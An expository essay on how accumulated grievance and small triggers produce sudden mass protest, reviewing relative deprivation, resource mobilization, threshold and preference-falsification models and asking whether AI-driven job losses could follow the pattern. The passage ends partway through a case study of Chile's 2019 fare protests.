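# Small Triggers and Accumulated Grievance: How AI Automation Might Provoke Sudden Unrest

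## What do "trigger" and "accumulated grievance" mean, and why apply them to AI?

In October 2019, the peak metro fare in Santiago, Chile, rose by 30 pesos, about four US cents. School students began jumping the turnstiles. By the end of the month, more than a million people had marched through the city in a single day, protesting over pensions, health care, wages and many other issues as well as the metro fare.

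Political scientists have long studied how small events can lead to large protests. In the common account, discontent builds up over years with little outward sign (the accumulated grievance), and then some event, often a minor one, brings people onto the streets (the trigger). This account may now apply to artificial intelligence (AI). If firms use AI to do work that people do today, some people will lose jobs, hours or chances to be hired, and some of them will blame somebody for it. Nobody knows whether such losses could build up quietly and then produce sudden mass protest, but researchers have spent half a century studying how other kinds of loss did or didn't lead to protest.

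A *grievance* is a felt wrong or loss for which people hold someone or something responsible. A worker who puts a job loss down to bad luck has no grievance in this sense. *Accumulated grievance* is discontent that has built up over time and that people have not yet expressed in collective action. A *trigger* is the event that immediately precedes a protest and sets it off. *Onset* is the start of a protest wave, as distinct from its size, duration or outcome. *Unrest* is collective disruption outside elections and courts, from peaceful mass marches to riots. Peaceful protest is an ordinary part of politics. Violence is a separate outcome, and the reasons people march may not explain it.

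Triggers and accumulated grievance are both hard to identify before a protest happens. Cities often raise fares, and a fare rise becomes a trigger only once a protest has followed it. Accumulated grievance is hard to see because, by definition, people have not acted on it yet. They may also hide it. Kuran (1989) argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who come to dislike their government tend to conceal this while the opposition looks weak. After any protest, an analyst can therefore always say that the grievance must have been there. Much of the academic dispute is about whether anyone can measure grievances independently of the protest they supposedly explain.

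### Deprivation, reversal and strain

The most influential account of where discontent comes from is *relative deprivation*, the gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they get or expect to get. According to Walker and Smith's *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research*, Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues first used the idea in 1949 to explain why American soldiers' satisfaction did not match their position in the army. The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr made it the core of his 1970 book *Why Men Rebel*. In *Why Men Rebel Redux* (2011), he repeated his original definition of relative deprivation as a perceived discrepancy between "value expectations", the goods and conditions of life people think they are rightfully entitled to, and "value capabilities", the ones they think they can get and keep.

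Both sides of the gap are perceptions, so poverty alone does not produce it. A comfortable person watching an expected career disappear may feel far more deprived than a very poor person who expects nothing better. Gurr distinguished three ways the gap can open. People's capabilities can fall while their expectations stay the same, as in a war or a slump. Their expectations can rise while their capabilities stay the same. Or both can rise together until capabilities stall or drop while expectations keep rising.

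This last pattern is the J-curve, which the political scientist James Davies had proposed in 1962. Davies held that revolution is most likely when a long period of rising expectations and rising satisfaction ends in a short, sharp reversal. The long improvement teaches people to expect more of the same, and the reversal then opens a gap much faster than a slow decline would. (The name comes from the line of satisfaction on a graph, a long climb with a hook at the end.)

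The statistical evidence supports about half of this idea. *Income Growth and Revolutions*, an analysis of 150 countries from 1919 to 2003, found that low short-term growth raises the probability of both attempted and successful revolutions. Revolutions also occurred more often after J-curves, but largely because a J-curve ends in an economic crisis, not because of the more complicated growth pattern that Davies described. So the fall seems to matter much more than the climb before it. Revolutions are far rarer and larger than protests, so this is only indirect evidence about events like those in Santiago.

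None of this explains why people act on one day and not another. The sociologist Neil Smelser addressed that question in *Theory of Collective Behavior* (1962) by separating *structural strain* from the *precipitating factor*. Structural strain is an ongoing deprivation or conflict built into how a society works. Before people act on it, they come to share a "generalized belief" about what is causing the trouble and what they could do about it. The precipitating factor comes next. *Value-Added Theory (1960s)*, a text from the Indian online lecture programme NPTEL, defines it as an act that "confirms a generalized belief or exaggerates the condition of strain". People must then mobilize, and the authorities must fail to contain them. Smelser called the scheme "value-added" by analogy with manufacturing, where each stage can work only on what the previous stage has delivered.

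The definition of a precipitating factor explains why a trigger's size is a poor guide to the unrest that follows. Thirty pesos is a trivial sum, but a fare rise of that size can strongly confirm a belief that the people who set prices don't care about the people who pay them. The same rise would not have that effect in a city where few people hold that belief.

In his otherwise admiring *Foreword to Neil Smelser's Theory of Collective Behavior*, written for the anniversary edition, the sociologist Gary Marx judged that the full theory had generally proved too complex, abstract and circular for other researchers to use whole. He concluded that its breakdown into components had lasted. It is hard to discuss this subject without one of Smelser's distinctions, between strain and precipitating factor.

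### If grievances are everywhere, they explain little

In the 1970s a group of sociologists attacked the whole approach. They argued that many people in every society have something to be angry about at nearly all times, yet revolts are rare. Because grievance is nearly constant, they reasoned, it can't explain why revolts start when they do, so something else must.

McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, were willing to assume that any society always has enough discontent to supply a movement's grass-roots support, provided that the movement is well organized and has the power and resources of an established elite group behind it. For some purposes they went further and supposed that organizers can define, create and manipulate grievances themselves. On this view, only the supply of money, labor and organization varies. They started from the economist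 Mancur Olson's puzzle of why any individual would take on the burden of supporting a movement when everyone in the group benefits if it wins, whether or not they took part. Someone has to reduce that burden or offer a reward, and that takes an organization.

Their best example is Medicare, the American public health insurance program for the elderly. By the early 1960s, old people had needed money for medical care for years, but they did not form groups to demand it until the legislation was already before Congress. A lobbying body created by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, then did the organizing.

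*Does Modernization Breed Revolution?* (Tilly, 1973), by the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, reports that in France since 1830, periods of rapid urbanization tended to produce less collective violence than other periods. This contradicts the idea that rapid change breeds discontent and discontent breeds violence, which implies that the periods of fastest change should be the most violent. Tilly also used Gurr's own data to challenge him. Gurr had analyzed more than 1,000 episodes of strife in 114 countries between 1961 and 1965, and the variables that explained the most included the illegitimacy of the regime, foreign support for dissidents and political discrimination. Tilly observed that it takes a long chain of inference to get from those variables to a state of mind.

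Tilly explained conflict by the claims groups make rather than by discontent. In his account, groups with some organization make demands on a government, and conflict follows when the government or other groups resist. He thought violence was mostly a by-product of this conflict. Most collective violence in Europe over the last few centuries involved agents of the state, and it grew out of assemblies, demonstrations and strikes of a kind that usually stayed peaceful.

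A related school added *political opportunity*, meaning the openings that a political system offers to challengers, such as powerful allies, divided elites, or a government unable or unwilling to repress them. If people protest when an opening appears, a researcher who wants to predict when protests will start should watch the government at least as closely as the people with grievances.

This is a strong objection, and Gurr eventually conceded much of it. He had never claimed that deprivation was sufficient, and his 1970 model also included people's beliefs about whether political action was justified and useful, and the balance between their capacity to act and the government's capacity to repress or divert them. By 2011 he accepted that research had mostly confirmed Tilly's view that organization is the immediate source of political action, but he fairly complained that Tilly had not examined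 how grievances shape the organizing.

The objection's premise is weak, though, because discontent can change within a particular group even if "there is always enough discontent" in total. When a plant closes or a currency collapses, people who had no special complaint in March can have a serious one in April. Even Tilly allowed that certain short-run crises promote conflict, because they change the likelihood that major groups will make or reject large claims.

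### Grievances that arrive suddenly

Edward Walsh, an American sociologist, based the reply on the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After the accident, people who had lived near the plant for years began to organize against it. Walsh called the accident a "suddenly imposed grievance". The communities' grievances had changed but their resources had not suddenly grown, so in this case at least, grievance was not a constant background condition.

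Walsh kept organization as part of his explanation. Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985), a study of public reactions to radioactive waste, cites him for the point that groups form more easily where "an organized protest ideology is already available". The anti-nuclear movement had supplied one well before the Three Mile Island accident. *Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) used surveys, newsletters and fieldwork to compare activists from four local protest groups that formed after the accident, and found two separate paths into activism. People in one region became activists in different ways after the same accident, which is a reason not to look for a single mechanism.

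*Disrupting the "Quotidian"* (Snow, Cress and colleagues, 1998) offers a more general version of this idea, which covers less extreme cases than a nuclear accident. It proposes that collective action becomes more likely when something disrupts the quotidian or threatens to. The quotidian is the set of routines and expectations that people take for granted, such as going to work, paying the rent and assuming that next year will look roughly like this one. This keeps the plausible part of the older theories but drops the claim that change in itself makes people rebel. Fast urbanization might leave most people's routines intact or improve them, whereas a threat to their livelihoods would disrupt them. Because the threat of disruption also counts, people may act before they have lost anything.

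### Standing disadvantage and worsening prospects

*Economic Grievances and Political Protest* (Kurer, Häusermann and colleagues, 2018) provides the most useful test for economic grievances because it measures being worse off than other people separately from being worse off than before. Earlier researchers had tended to treat the two as the same thing.

They took four waves of the European Social Survey from 2006 to 2012, covering 28 countries and the financial crisis, with more than 200,000 respondents. They counted people as protesters if, in the past year, they had joined a demonstration, signed a petition, boycotted a product or worn a campaign badge. About a third had done at least one of these. To measure grievance they did not ask people how they felt, which avoids the circularity that had dogged the older work. They sorted respondents into eight occupational classes and used the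 unemployment rate in each class:

- standing disadvantage = unemployment in the person's class − unemployment in the whole country
- worsening prospects = unemployment in the person's class this year − unemployment in the same class last year

(The authors' own names for these are "relative status" and "deprivation". The first is confusing, since a high score means a bad position.)

Spain in 2012, when national unemployment in their data stood at 21.1%, shows how far the two can diverge.

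| Occupational class in Spain | Unemployment, 2011 | Unemployment, 2012 | Standing disadvantage (points) | Worsening prospects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production workers | 26.6% | 33.1% | +12.0 | +6.4 |
| Large employers and liberal professionals | 6.3% | 9.3% | −11.8 | +3.0 |

Production workers did badly on both measures. Employers and professionals still had some of the lowest unemployment in the country, but it had risen by half in a year.

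The two measures had opposite effects. With controls for age, education, union membership and other factors, the coefficient on standing disadvantage was −2.9 and the one on worsening prospects was +2.2. These are changes in the log odds of protesting, with unemployment measured as a share between 0 and 1. Ten extra points of standing disadvantage multiply the odds of protesting by about 0.75, while a ten-point rise in a class's unemployment over one year multiplies them by about 1.24. If the chance of having protested starts at one in three, the first change lowers it to roughly 27% and the second raises it to roughly 38%.

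Kurer and colleagues explain the difference through resources and motivation. People with a long-standing disadvantage tend to have less money, less education and fewer of the skills that political activity requires, and they may have learned that nobody listens. People whose position is getting worse can be at any level of society, so many still have those resources, and they have a reason to use them. In line with this, a supplementary analysis found that worsening prospects were more closely associated with dissatisfaction with the economy and the government, while long-standing disadvantage was more closely tied to gloom about the household's own income. The result also helps to explain why decades of studies disagreed about whether hardship makes people protest, since some measured the level of hardship and others measured the change in it.

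The direction of the effect looks solid, since it held under several definitions of protest and in a sample restricted to the years up to 2008. But a ten-point jump in one year is very unusual. The standard deviation of the yearly change in these data was only 1.5 points, and a change of that size raises the odds of protesting by about 3%, which is less than one percentage point for a typical person. By contrast, belonging to an association other than a union multiplied the odds by about 3.6. This isn't a clean causal estimate, because people who join associations may already be more inclined to protest, but it fits McCarthy and Zald's argument.

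The effect of grievance also depended on organization. The researchers used newswire reports to calculate how the number of protests in each country had changed from the year before. Where visible protest was increasing, worsening prospects mobilized people more strongly and standing disadvantage held them back less. They estimated that the discouraging effect of standing disadvantage disappears once a country has about 180 more reported protests than in the previous year, a very large increase. They suggest that visible protest makes joining easier, shows people that others are willing to act, and encourages them to see a private loss as a shared grievance with a culprit. *Economic Grievances, Political Grievances, and Protest* (Kriesi, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a later study by an overlapping team, found that economic protest was especially pronounced when economic conditions and dissatisfaction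 with the political system got worse together.

So each camp was describing part of the process. Changes in people's prospects shift who is inclined to protest, and whether they do depends heavily on organization and openings. The survey work cannot explain how unrest starts. Kurer and colleagues measured whether individuals took part in any protest activity, including petitions, over twelve months. They did not study violence or when a wave of protest begins.

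### Why AI raises the question

AI could create the kind of grievance that mobilizes people, because it may quickly worsen prospects for workers who are used to economic security. Earlier waves of automation mostly affected manual and routine work. AI systems can draft, code, translate and analyze, so they threaten the expectations of many people with degrees, professional networks and some experience in making themselves heard.

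If the Spanish coefficients are applied to the two groups, production workers' standing disadvantage lowers their odds of protesting by about 30%, while their worsening prospects raise them by about 15%. For employers and professionals, standing advantage raises the odds by about 41% and worsening prospects raise them by about 7%. This is only an illustration, since Kurer and colleagues estimated the two effects in separate models. Still, it suggests that a modest shock to a secure group could produce more protest than a severe shock to an insecure one. Tilly similarly observed that groups losing their place in politics tend to defend threatened privileges in strongly moral terms, appealing to tradition and to particular agreements.

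The pattern might not apply to AI, for two reasons. The losses may be hard to blame on anyone, for instance if firms hire fewer beginners but dismiss nobody, and would then cause little grievance. Timing may also matter, because prospects can't keep getting worse forever. Once a group's decline ends, it is left with a lasting disadvantage, which in the European data was associated with less protest. If AI works the same way, unrest would be most likely during the years of decline, and the people who lost most might protest less afterwards without being any more content.

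## How can a small event set off mass protest?

A city can stay quiet for years and then fill with marchers within a week, although most people's circumstances don't change that fast. The usual explanation is that few people want to demonstrate alone, but many would join if they saw that a demonstration was already large. Turnout then depends on whether each person who joins brings in the next, so one or two people can determine whether thousands of others protest.

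### A crowd of one hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) built the standard model of this process. He gave each person a *threshold*, the number or share of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. A threshold reflects everything that affects the decision, such as anger, fear of arrest and the appeal of the cause, so two people with the same threshold may have different politics. His example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to a peaceful march or a strike.

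In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. A chain like this, in which each person's joining brings the next person to their threshold, is a *cascade*.

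If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second and the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming the full riot on "a crowd of radicals" and the broken window on a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. He concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does.

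The general form is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x. If a share r is taking part now, then at the next step everyone with a threshold of r or less will take part:

- next turnout = F(current turnout)
- turnout stops changing when r = F(r)

If nobody is rioting at first, turnout rises to the lowest value of r that satisfies the second line and stays there. In the original crowd, whenever n people are rioting, n + 1 people have thresholds of n or less, so the riot grows by one person at each step until everyone has joined. In the altered crowd, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so turnout stops at one.

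A riot of all 100 would also sustain itself in the altered crowd, but the crowd needs one more volunteer to get there. If anyone else joins the window-breaker, for any reason, the people with threshold 2 will follow, and then everyone else. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the condition for a complete cascade: at every level of turnout n, more than n people must have thresholds of n or less. If this fails at even one level, the cascade stops.

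On a graph, the resting points are where the curve F meets the diagonal, where F(r) = r. Turnout gets stuck at a low level if the curve dips below the diagonal early on. If the dip is shallow, a slight upward shift in F lifts the whole early part of the curve above the diagonal. The low resting point then disappears, and turnout keeps climbing to the next one, which may be close to 100%.

A crowd with exactly one person at each threshold is artificial, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varied only the standard deviation. As it rose towards 12.2, the final number of rioters increased gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, the number of rioters jumped to nearly 100.

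The average had not changed, but a wider spread puts more people at both extremes, and the people at the low end go first. About 0.6% of this population would riot alone if the standard deviation were 10, compared with about 2% if it were 12.2. So a society could come much closer to sudden unrest because a small minority had become angrier, and a survey that reported only the average would not show this change.

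Chance can also lead one city to riot while another with the same mix of people does not. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About 37% of these crowds would contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% would contain exactly one starter and nobody willing to be second. About half the crowds would therefore produce no riot or a single rioter, even though the city's population as a whole would riot.

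The number of incidents also matters. If each incident has a one-in-ten chance of growing into a large riot, a town with one incident has a 10% chance of a large riot, while a city with ten incidents has a 65% chance of at least one. Granovetter suggested this as one reason American cities with larger Black populations had more riots in the 1960s, without assuming that people in those cities were angrier.

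### Grievance that grows out of sight

Granovetter took thresholds as given, while Kuran derived them from the gap between what people think and what they say. A person's *private preference* is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their *public preference* is the one they show to others. People engage in *preference falsification* when they hide their real opinion in public because voicing it would have bad consequences for them.

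In his model, each person publicly backs either the government or the opposition, and cares about two things. One is reputation: each side rewards its supporters, and a larger side can reward them more. The other is integrity, since people dislike pretending. Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let S be the share of people they expect to back the opposition openly. They side with the opposition when

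- opposition's reward(S) + integrity(x) > government's reward(1 − S) + integrity(1 − x)

As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so many people have a value of S at which they switch. This threshold is lower for people who privately dislike the government more. Nobody in this model expects to change the outcome alone. People join for personal reasons, which is one answer to Olson's puzzle about why anyone joins a movement.

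Kuran returned to the idea in *Now out of Never* (1991), on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. An example with ten imaginary people shows how grievance can grow with no visible change. Each person's threshold is the number of people who must be protesting before that person joins, and "never" marks someone who will not protest whatever the others do.

| Situation | Thresholds of the ten people | Number protesting |
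|---|---|---|
| Before a decline in living standards | 0, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, never, never | 1 |
| After the decline | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 1 |
| After the decline and a minor incident | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 9 |
| The same incident without the decline | 0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, never, never | 2 |

The decline makes eight of the ten people more willing to protest, but an onlooker still sees only one protester. Then an official insults one person, who becomes willing to join a single protester instead of waiting for two, and nine people end up protesting. If the official had insulted the same person before the decline, only two people would have protested.

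Kuran proposed measuring this hidden change by what he called revolutionary potential, which is the possible jump in public opposition minus the push needed to start it. He worked through a series of cases in which conditions became more favorable to the opposition while public opposition stayed at zero. When no large opposition could sustain itself, the potential was 0. It rose to 0.3 when a push of 50% of the population could have led to 80% opposition, and to 0.8 when a push of 20% could have led to unanimous opposition. When the required push fell to 15%, the potential reached 0.85.

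His main historical example is Iran. When the Shah founded a new party four years before the 1979 revolution, most politically important Iranians rushed to join it, but accounts written after the revolution revealed that many had resented joining. On this view, theories that trace revolts directly to discontent leave out whether people expect others to protest with them. A hungry person who expects to protest alone has reason to stay home, since protesting may lead to prison without relieving the hunger.

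### Turnout as information

In Kuran's account, a growing protest makes it safer and more rewarding for people to say what they really think. The political scientist Lohmann (1994) argued in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* that people also learn about the government from how many others turn out. Each East German knew something about how badly the state had treated them, but not whether their experience was typical. People who marched despite some risk gave everyone else evidence that theirs was typical.

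She tested this account against 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, about 1,200 people gathered at the city's St Nicholas Church on September 4, 1989, with banners calling for an open country. From September 25, people demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, puts the largest crowd, on November 6, at over 300,000. The Berlin Wall opened that week. East Germany had not had mass demonstrations since 1953, when the regime violently suppressed a revolt by 500,000 people.

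If people treat turnout as information, surprise matters more than size. A crowd of 10,000 is startling where people expected 500 but disappointing where they expected 50,000. Onlookers learn much more from seeing cautious neighbors in the crowd than from seeing people who protest against everything. This account also explains why protests fade. Once everyone knows that the regime is bad and that others agree, they learn nothing new from another march. Lohmann found that the Monday demonstrations "died a slow death" as their informational role declined.

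Expectations can matter even when nobody has anything to learn about the government. Lohmann described ten people who can overturn a regime if at least three of them revolt. Each knows their own cost of taking part, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and values a new regime at 1. Each revolts if the chance that their participation will be decisive is greater than their cost. If c is the cost below which people take part, it must satisfy

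- probability that exactly 2 of the other 9 take part = c

The three solutions are 0, about 0.036 and about 0.28. With the first, nobody ever revolts. With the second, a revolt succeeds less than once in 200 tries, and with the third it succeeds more than half the time. The people and their grievances are identical in all three cases, and only their expectations of one another differ.

### What accumulation does and what a trigger does

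In these models, accumulated grievance lowers thresholds, and Granovetter's equation implies that almost all of this decline can happen before anything noticeable occurs in the streets. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the average slowly falls as life gets worse. At an average threshold of 30%, about 0.1% of people protest. At 25%, fewer than 1% do, at 22%, fewer than 3% do, and at 21%, practically everyone does.

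A trigger can set off the cascade by adding first movers, as the insult did in the group of ten, or by making people less afraid. Kuran argues that the French and Iranian revolutions both came after repression eased. The Shah gave the press more freedom and opened some military trials to the public, partly to preempt pressure from US President Jimmy Carter, and then wavered over using force against the crowds. These measures were popular, so a trigger need not be a new injury.

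A trigger can also coordinate timing by bringing people who are already willing to act to the same place at once. On February 23, 1917, the crowds on the streets of Petrograd included people queuing for food because of rumors of a shortage, 20,000 locked-out workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers and many women marching for Women's Day. The Romanov dynasty fell within four days. In Leipzig, the weekly prayers for peace at St Nicholas also coordinated protesters, because anyone who wanted to protest knew to go there on a Monday.

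Kuran thought that private discontent can prepare a revolution but can't start one by itself, because he assumed that even the government's bitterest opponents will stay silent if they expect to be alone. In Granovetter's version, a few people will act alone, so discontent can start a cascade by itself, as it does when the average threshold falls from 22% to 21%. People will probably still call some event from that day the trigger.

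In 2002, Joshua Epstein published an agent-based model of civil violence that included police. In an agent-based model, many simulated people follow simple rules. Each agent's grievance is its hardship multiplied by one minus the government's legitimacy. An agent rebels if its grievance exceeds the perceived risk of arrest by a set margin, and that risk falls as more nearby agents rebel. In Epstein's runs, a sudden loss of legitimacy produced larger outbursts than a greater loss spread over many small steps, because during a slow decline the police could arrest the angriest agents a few at a time. A slow decline therefore doesn't always build toward a large outburst. If arrest, emigration or exhaustion removes first movers as fast as they appear, there may be nobody left to start a cascade.

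### How well do the models stand up?

The biggest weakness of threshold models is that nobody can observe a person's threshold until that person acts. Granovetter suggested inferring thresholds from the order in which people joined, and admitted that this is a "tautological procedure" with little explanatory power. Closely spaced thresholds can explain afterward why a small incident led to a huge protest, and a gap between thresholds can explain why it led to nothing. Because some set of thresholds will fit almost any outcome, a good fit to one past protest is very weak evidence for the model.

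A real test of the threshold model has to estimate thresholds in one place and predict behavior in another. Granovetter reports an attempt by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how a woman's characteristics related to her threshold, then predicted the results in the other five. The model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when these characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many predictions were almost exact. But Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics in advance, and adopting contraception is very different from joining a riot.

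Preference falsification has a similar problem. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that before an uprising, people hiding their views look just like contented citizens. This goes a little too far, since private opinion can sometimes be measured. According to *Now out of Never*, the Czechoslovak government produced a bulletin of opinion research and reminded its pollsters in every issue not to show it even to "friends and acquaintances". But historians often depend on what people said afterwards, and Kuran's theory gives a reason to distrust those accounts, because once a revolution has won, it is prudent to claim that one had always opposed the old regime.

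Surveys have the same problem. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and his colleagues questioned 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many remembered believing that their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann doubted that they would have given the same answers if the revolution had failed. Opp replied that survey data still reveal far more about the protesters than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions and no empirical input. Both criticisms seem fair.

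Simulations can at least test whether the theory is internally consistent. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (Lustick and Miodownik, 2020) turned Kuran's model into a computer program, which required specifying details he had left open. With some refinements, the program produced the pattern Kuran had set out to explain, in which cascades are rare but sweeping. Lustick and Miodownik then varied how much of everyone else's behavior each simulated citizen could see. This strongly affected the chance of a cascade, and how much the "early followers" could see mattered considerably more than the influence of the first movers.

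That result suggests that someone may usually be willing to act first, and that the harder question is whether the people who would join second and third find out. But the result comes from simulated citizens, so it shows only that Kuran's mechanism can generate rare, sweeping revolutions, not that it generated the real ones.

Macy and Evtushenko questioned a different assumption, that people follow their thresholds exactly. They let simulated people act slightly at random, so that someone whose threshold is 20 points above current turnout still has about a 2% chance of joining at each step. This made outcomes more predictable. Small gaps in the distribution of thresholds no longer stopped a cascade, because someone eventually joined before turnout reached their threshold, and a group with no instigator could produce one by chance. These effects were stronger in larger groups. The outcome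 in Granovetter's model may therefore depend so heavily on one person's threshold partly because the model assumes people follow their thresholds exactly. In a large population whose members act slightly at random, the strength of the underlying grievance should matter more and the exact trigger less.

The most direct evidence goes against the central assumption of threshold models, that people become more likely to protest when they expect more others to join. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, ran a field experiment with more than 1,200 university students in Hong Kong before the annual July 1 pro-democracy march. They asked the students how many of their classmates they expected to attend. A day before the march, they told a random subset how many classmates were planning to go. Students who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became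 less likely to march, and students who learned that it was lower became more likely to.

The students seem to have felt they could leave the march to others. This doesn't refute threshold models in general. The July 1 march was a regular event at which people had little reason to fear arrest, so a larger crowd added little safety, and the students already knew that the movement was substantial. People may need company at a first, dangerous protest but feel free to skip a routine one. Still, modelers had mostly assumed that protest by some people makes others more likely to join, and here it made them less likely to. Cantoni and colleagues also point out that researchers usually study movements that have already become large and successful, which leaves out the cases where protesters failed to attract others.

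A larger crowd may not make a dangerous protest safer. Slee notes that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as the crowd grew, because a government can ignore a small protest but not a huge one. He suggests that people may join large protests because large protests matter more.

### Friends and organizers

In the basic model, everyone sees everyone else and gives each person equal weight, but real people pay more attention to those they know. Granovetter gave the example of someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 people are rioting. If 15 of this person's 20 friends are rioting, and friends count double, the rioters seem to make up 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins.

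Friendship can also stop a riot. When Granovetter and his colleagues simulated the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 and gave friends extra weight, the most common result was a single rioter instead of 100. The cascade depended on each person responding to the whole crowd, and it stopped when the next person in line gave more weight to friends who had stayed out.

People recruit each other to protest, as well as watching what others do. Being asked by someone one knows is a well-established key reason for taking part, and Walgrave and Wouters (2014) start from this finding in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, which uses data on more than 7,000 participants in 48 European demonstrations. An invitation gives a person a companion, a time and a reason not to stay at home. A threshold model can represent these effects as a lower threshold for joining, but it then leaves out the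 recruiter's work in lowering it.

Slee also complains that modelers tend to leave out unions, churches, shared identities and national symbols, because network models have an obvious place for messages between individuals but not for these. This is less true of Kuran, who described how leaders expose hidden discontent, change people's private views and reward those who join. In Iran, the revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, spent much of his effort persuading soldiers that the crowds were their brothers, because one soldier's defection mattered more than one civilian's.

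Organizers probably matter much more in some protests than in others. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, by Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern, argues that no group organized the decisive Leipzig gathering on October 9, 1989. In *East Germany 1989*, Dale reports their conclusion that opposition groups stayed marginal and accepts the research behind it, although his impression was that members of those groups were much more likely to attend. The Leipzig protests fit cascade theory better than most cases do, but even there the church had spent years establishing the Monday meeting.

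### Do people hide their opinions in democracies?

Kuran developed his theory mainly for dictatorships, and predicted that revolutions there would keep surprising the world. Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, on the Arab uprisings of 2011, says that unforeseen uprisings are possible "wherever repression keeps people from expressing their political preferences openly". Most people in a democracy can criticize AI to a pollster, a journalist or a friend with almost no risk, so a large body of opinion probably could not stay hidden there.

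Kuran extended the idea to democracies, arguing that many Americans privately opposed affirmative action but kept quiet for fear of censure. Slee thinks many people would find this exaggerated, and warns that the concept makes it dangerously easy to attribute one's own views to a silent majority. People who hate AI and people who love it face the same temptation.

Cascades can still happen where speech is free, because people can be open about their opinions without knowing who would act on them. Before October 2019, Chileans could complain freely about pensions but couldn't tell how many others would march. Threshold models require only uncertainty about who would act, so they can apply in democracies even where preference falsification does not.

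The workplace is the most likely exception. Employees at a company that is enthusiastic about AI may have good reason to sound enthusiastic too, especially if its managers will decide who keeps their job. If many employees hide their doubts, each may think they are alone in having them, and managers will hear little about them. This is only a guess based on Kuran's model, but firms do have some of the power over people's livelihoods that makes people careful about what they say under a dictatorship.

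Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than tenured teachers, because being one of a few strikers is riskier for someone who is easy to fire. If AI makes jobs less secure, workers could therefore have a stronger grievance but be more reluctant to be the first to act on it at work. People who have already lost their jobs can't be fired for protesting, but they no longer see the colleagues who might have asked them to join.

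## Which small events became triggers, and which did not?

Threshold models explain how a small event could set off mass protest, but governments often raise fares, taxes and their own pay, and hardly any of these decisions lead to one. The exceptions include a fare rise in Chile in 2019, a tax rise in France in 2018 and a pay rise for politicians in Indonesia in 2025. In all three countries, people had been discontented for years before the trigger. In Chile and Indonesia, the state's response to the first protests became a second trigger and brought out far more people.

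### Chile: a fare rise and a closed metro

Santiago's new fares took effect on October 6, 2019. Diario Oficial (2019), Chile's official gazette, records that a panel of transport experts had ordered a 10-peso rise in adult fares. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Cronología de la protesta social* (2019), the peak metro fare rose by 30 pesos, to 830, while the fare for the quietest hours fell by 30 pesos, to 640.

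On October 8 the economy minister, Juan Andrés Fontaine, defended the government by pointing to the cheaper off-peak fare. He told commuters that anyone who left home early enough to ride at seven in the morning could pay less than before. EnSegundos' *Se disculpa el ministro chileno que pidió madrugar para pagar menos* (2019) reports that the remark outraged much of the population. Fontaine apologized on October 24 and offered to resign.

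School students had acted first. *Chile's 2019 October Protests and the Student Movement* (Palacios-Valladares, 2020) recounts that on October 7 a national forum of student groups called on people to jump the turnstiles. The student fare had not gone up, and the government used this against them, according to Latin America Bureau's *Chileans demand the right to live in dignity*. So the students had no money of their own at stake, but they had been clashing with the police for months over a 2018 law that let schools expel students accused of taking part in violent protests.

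The standing grievance was much broader. According to Palacios-Valladares, researchers agree that people were deeply dissatisfied with Chile's economic and political institutions. Wages were flat, basic services were expensive, households were in debt, and many Chileans thought the people running the country were greedy and out of touch. Transport was also a burden. WRI's *What Chile's Protests Reveal About the Country's Transport Inequalities* cites an estimate that it took 28% of a low-income household's income in Santiago and less than 2% of a high-income household's. Palacios-Valladares gives a lower figure, 11.3%, for what low-income working families spent on the metro.

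Chilean protesters used the slogan "It wasn't thirty pesos, it was thirty years," referring to the three decades since the country's return to democracy. In *Revisiting the Chilean Social Uprising*, Joignant and Garrido-Vergara review eight books on the uprising and complain that many offer political criticism with little evidence. They also point out that a 1998 United Nations report had already described a diffuse malaise in Chile. A grievance that old may help explain the uprising's size, but it can't explain why the uprising began in October 2019.

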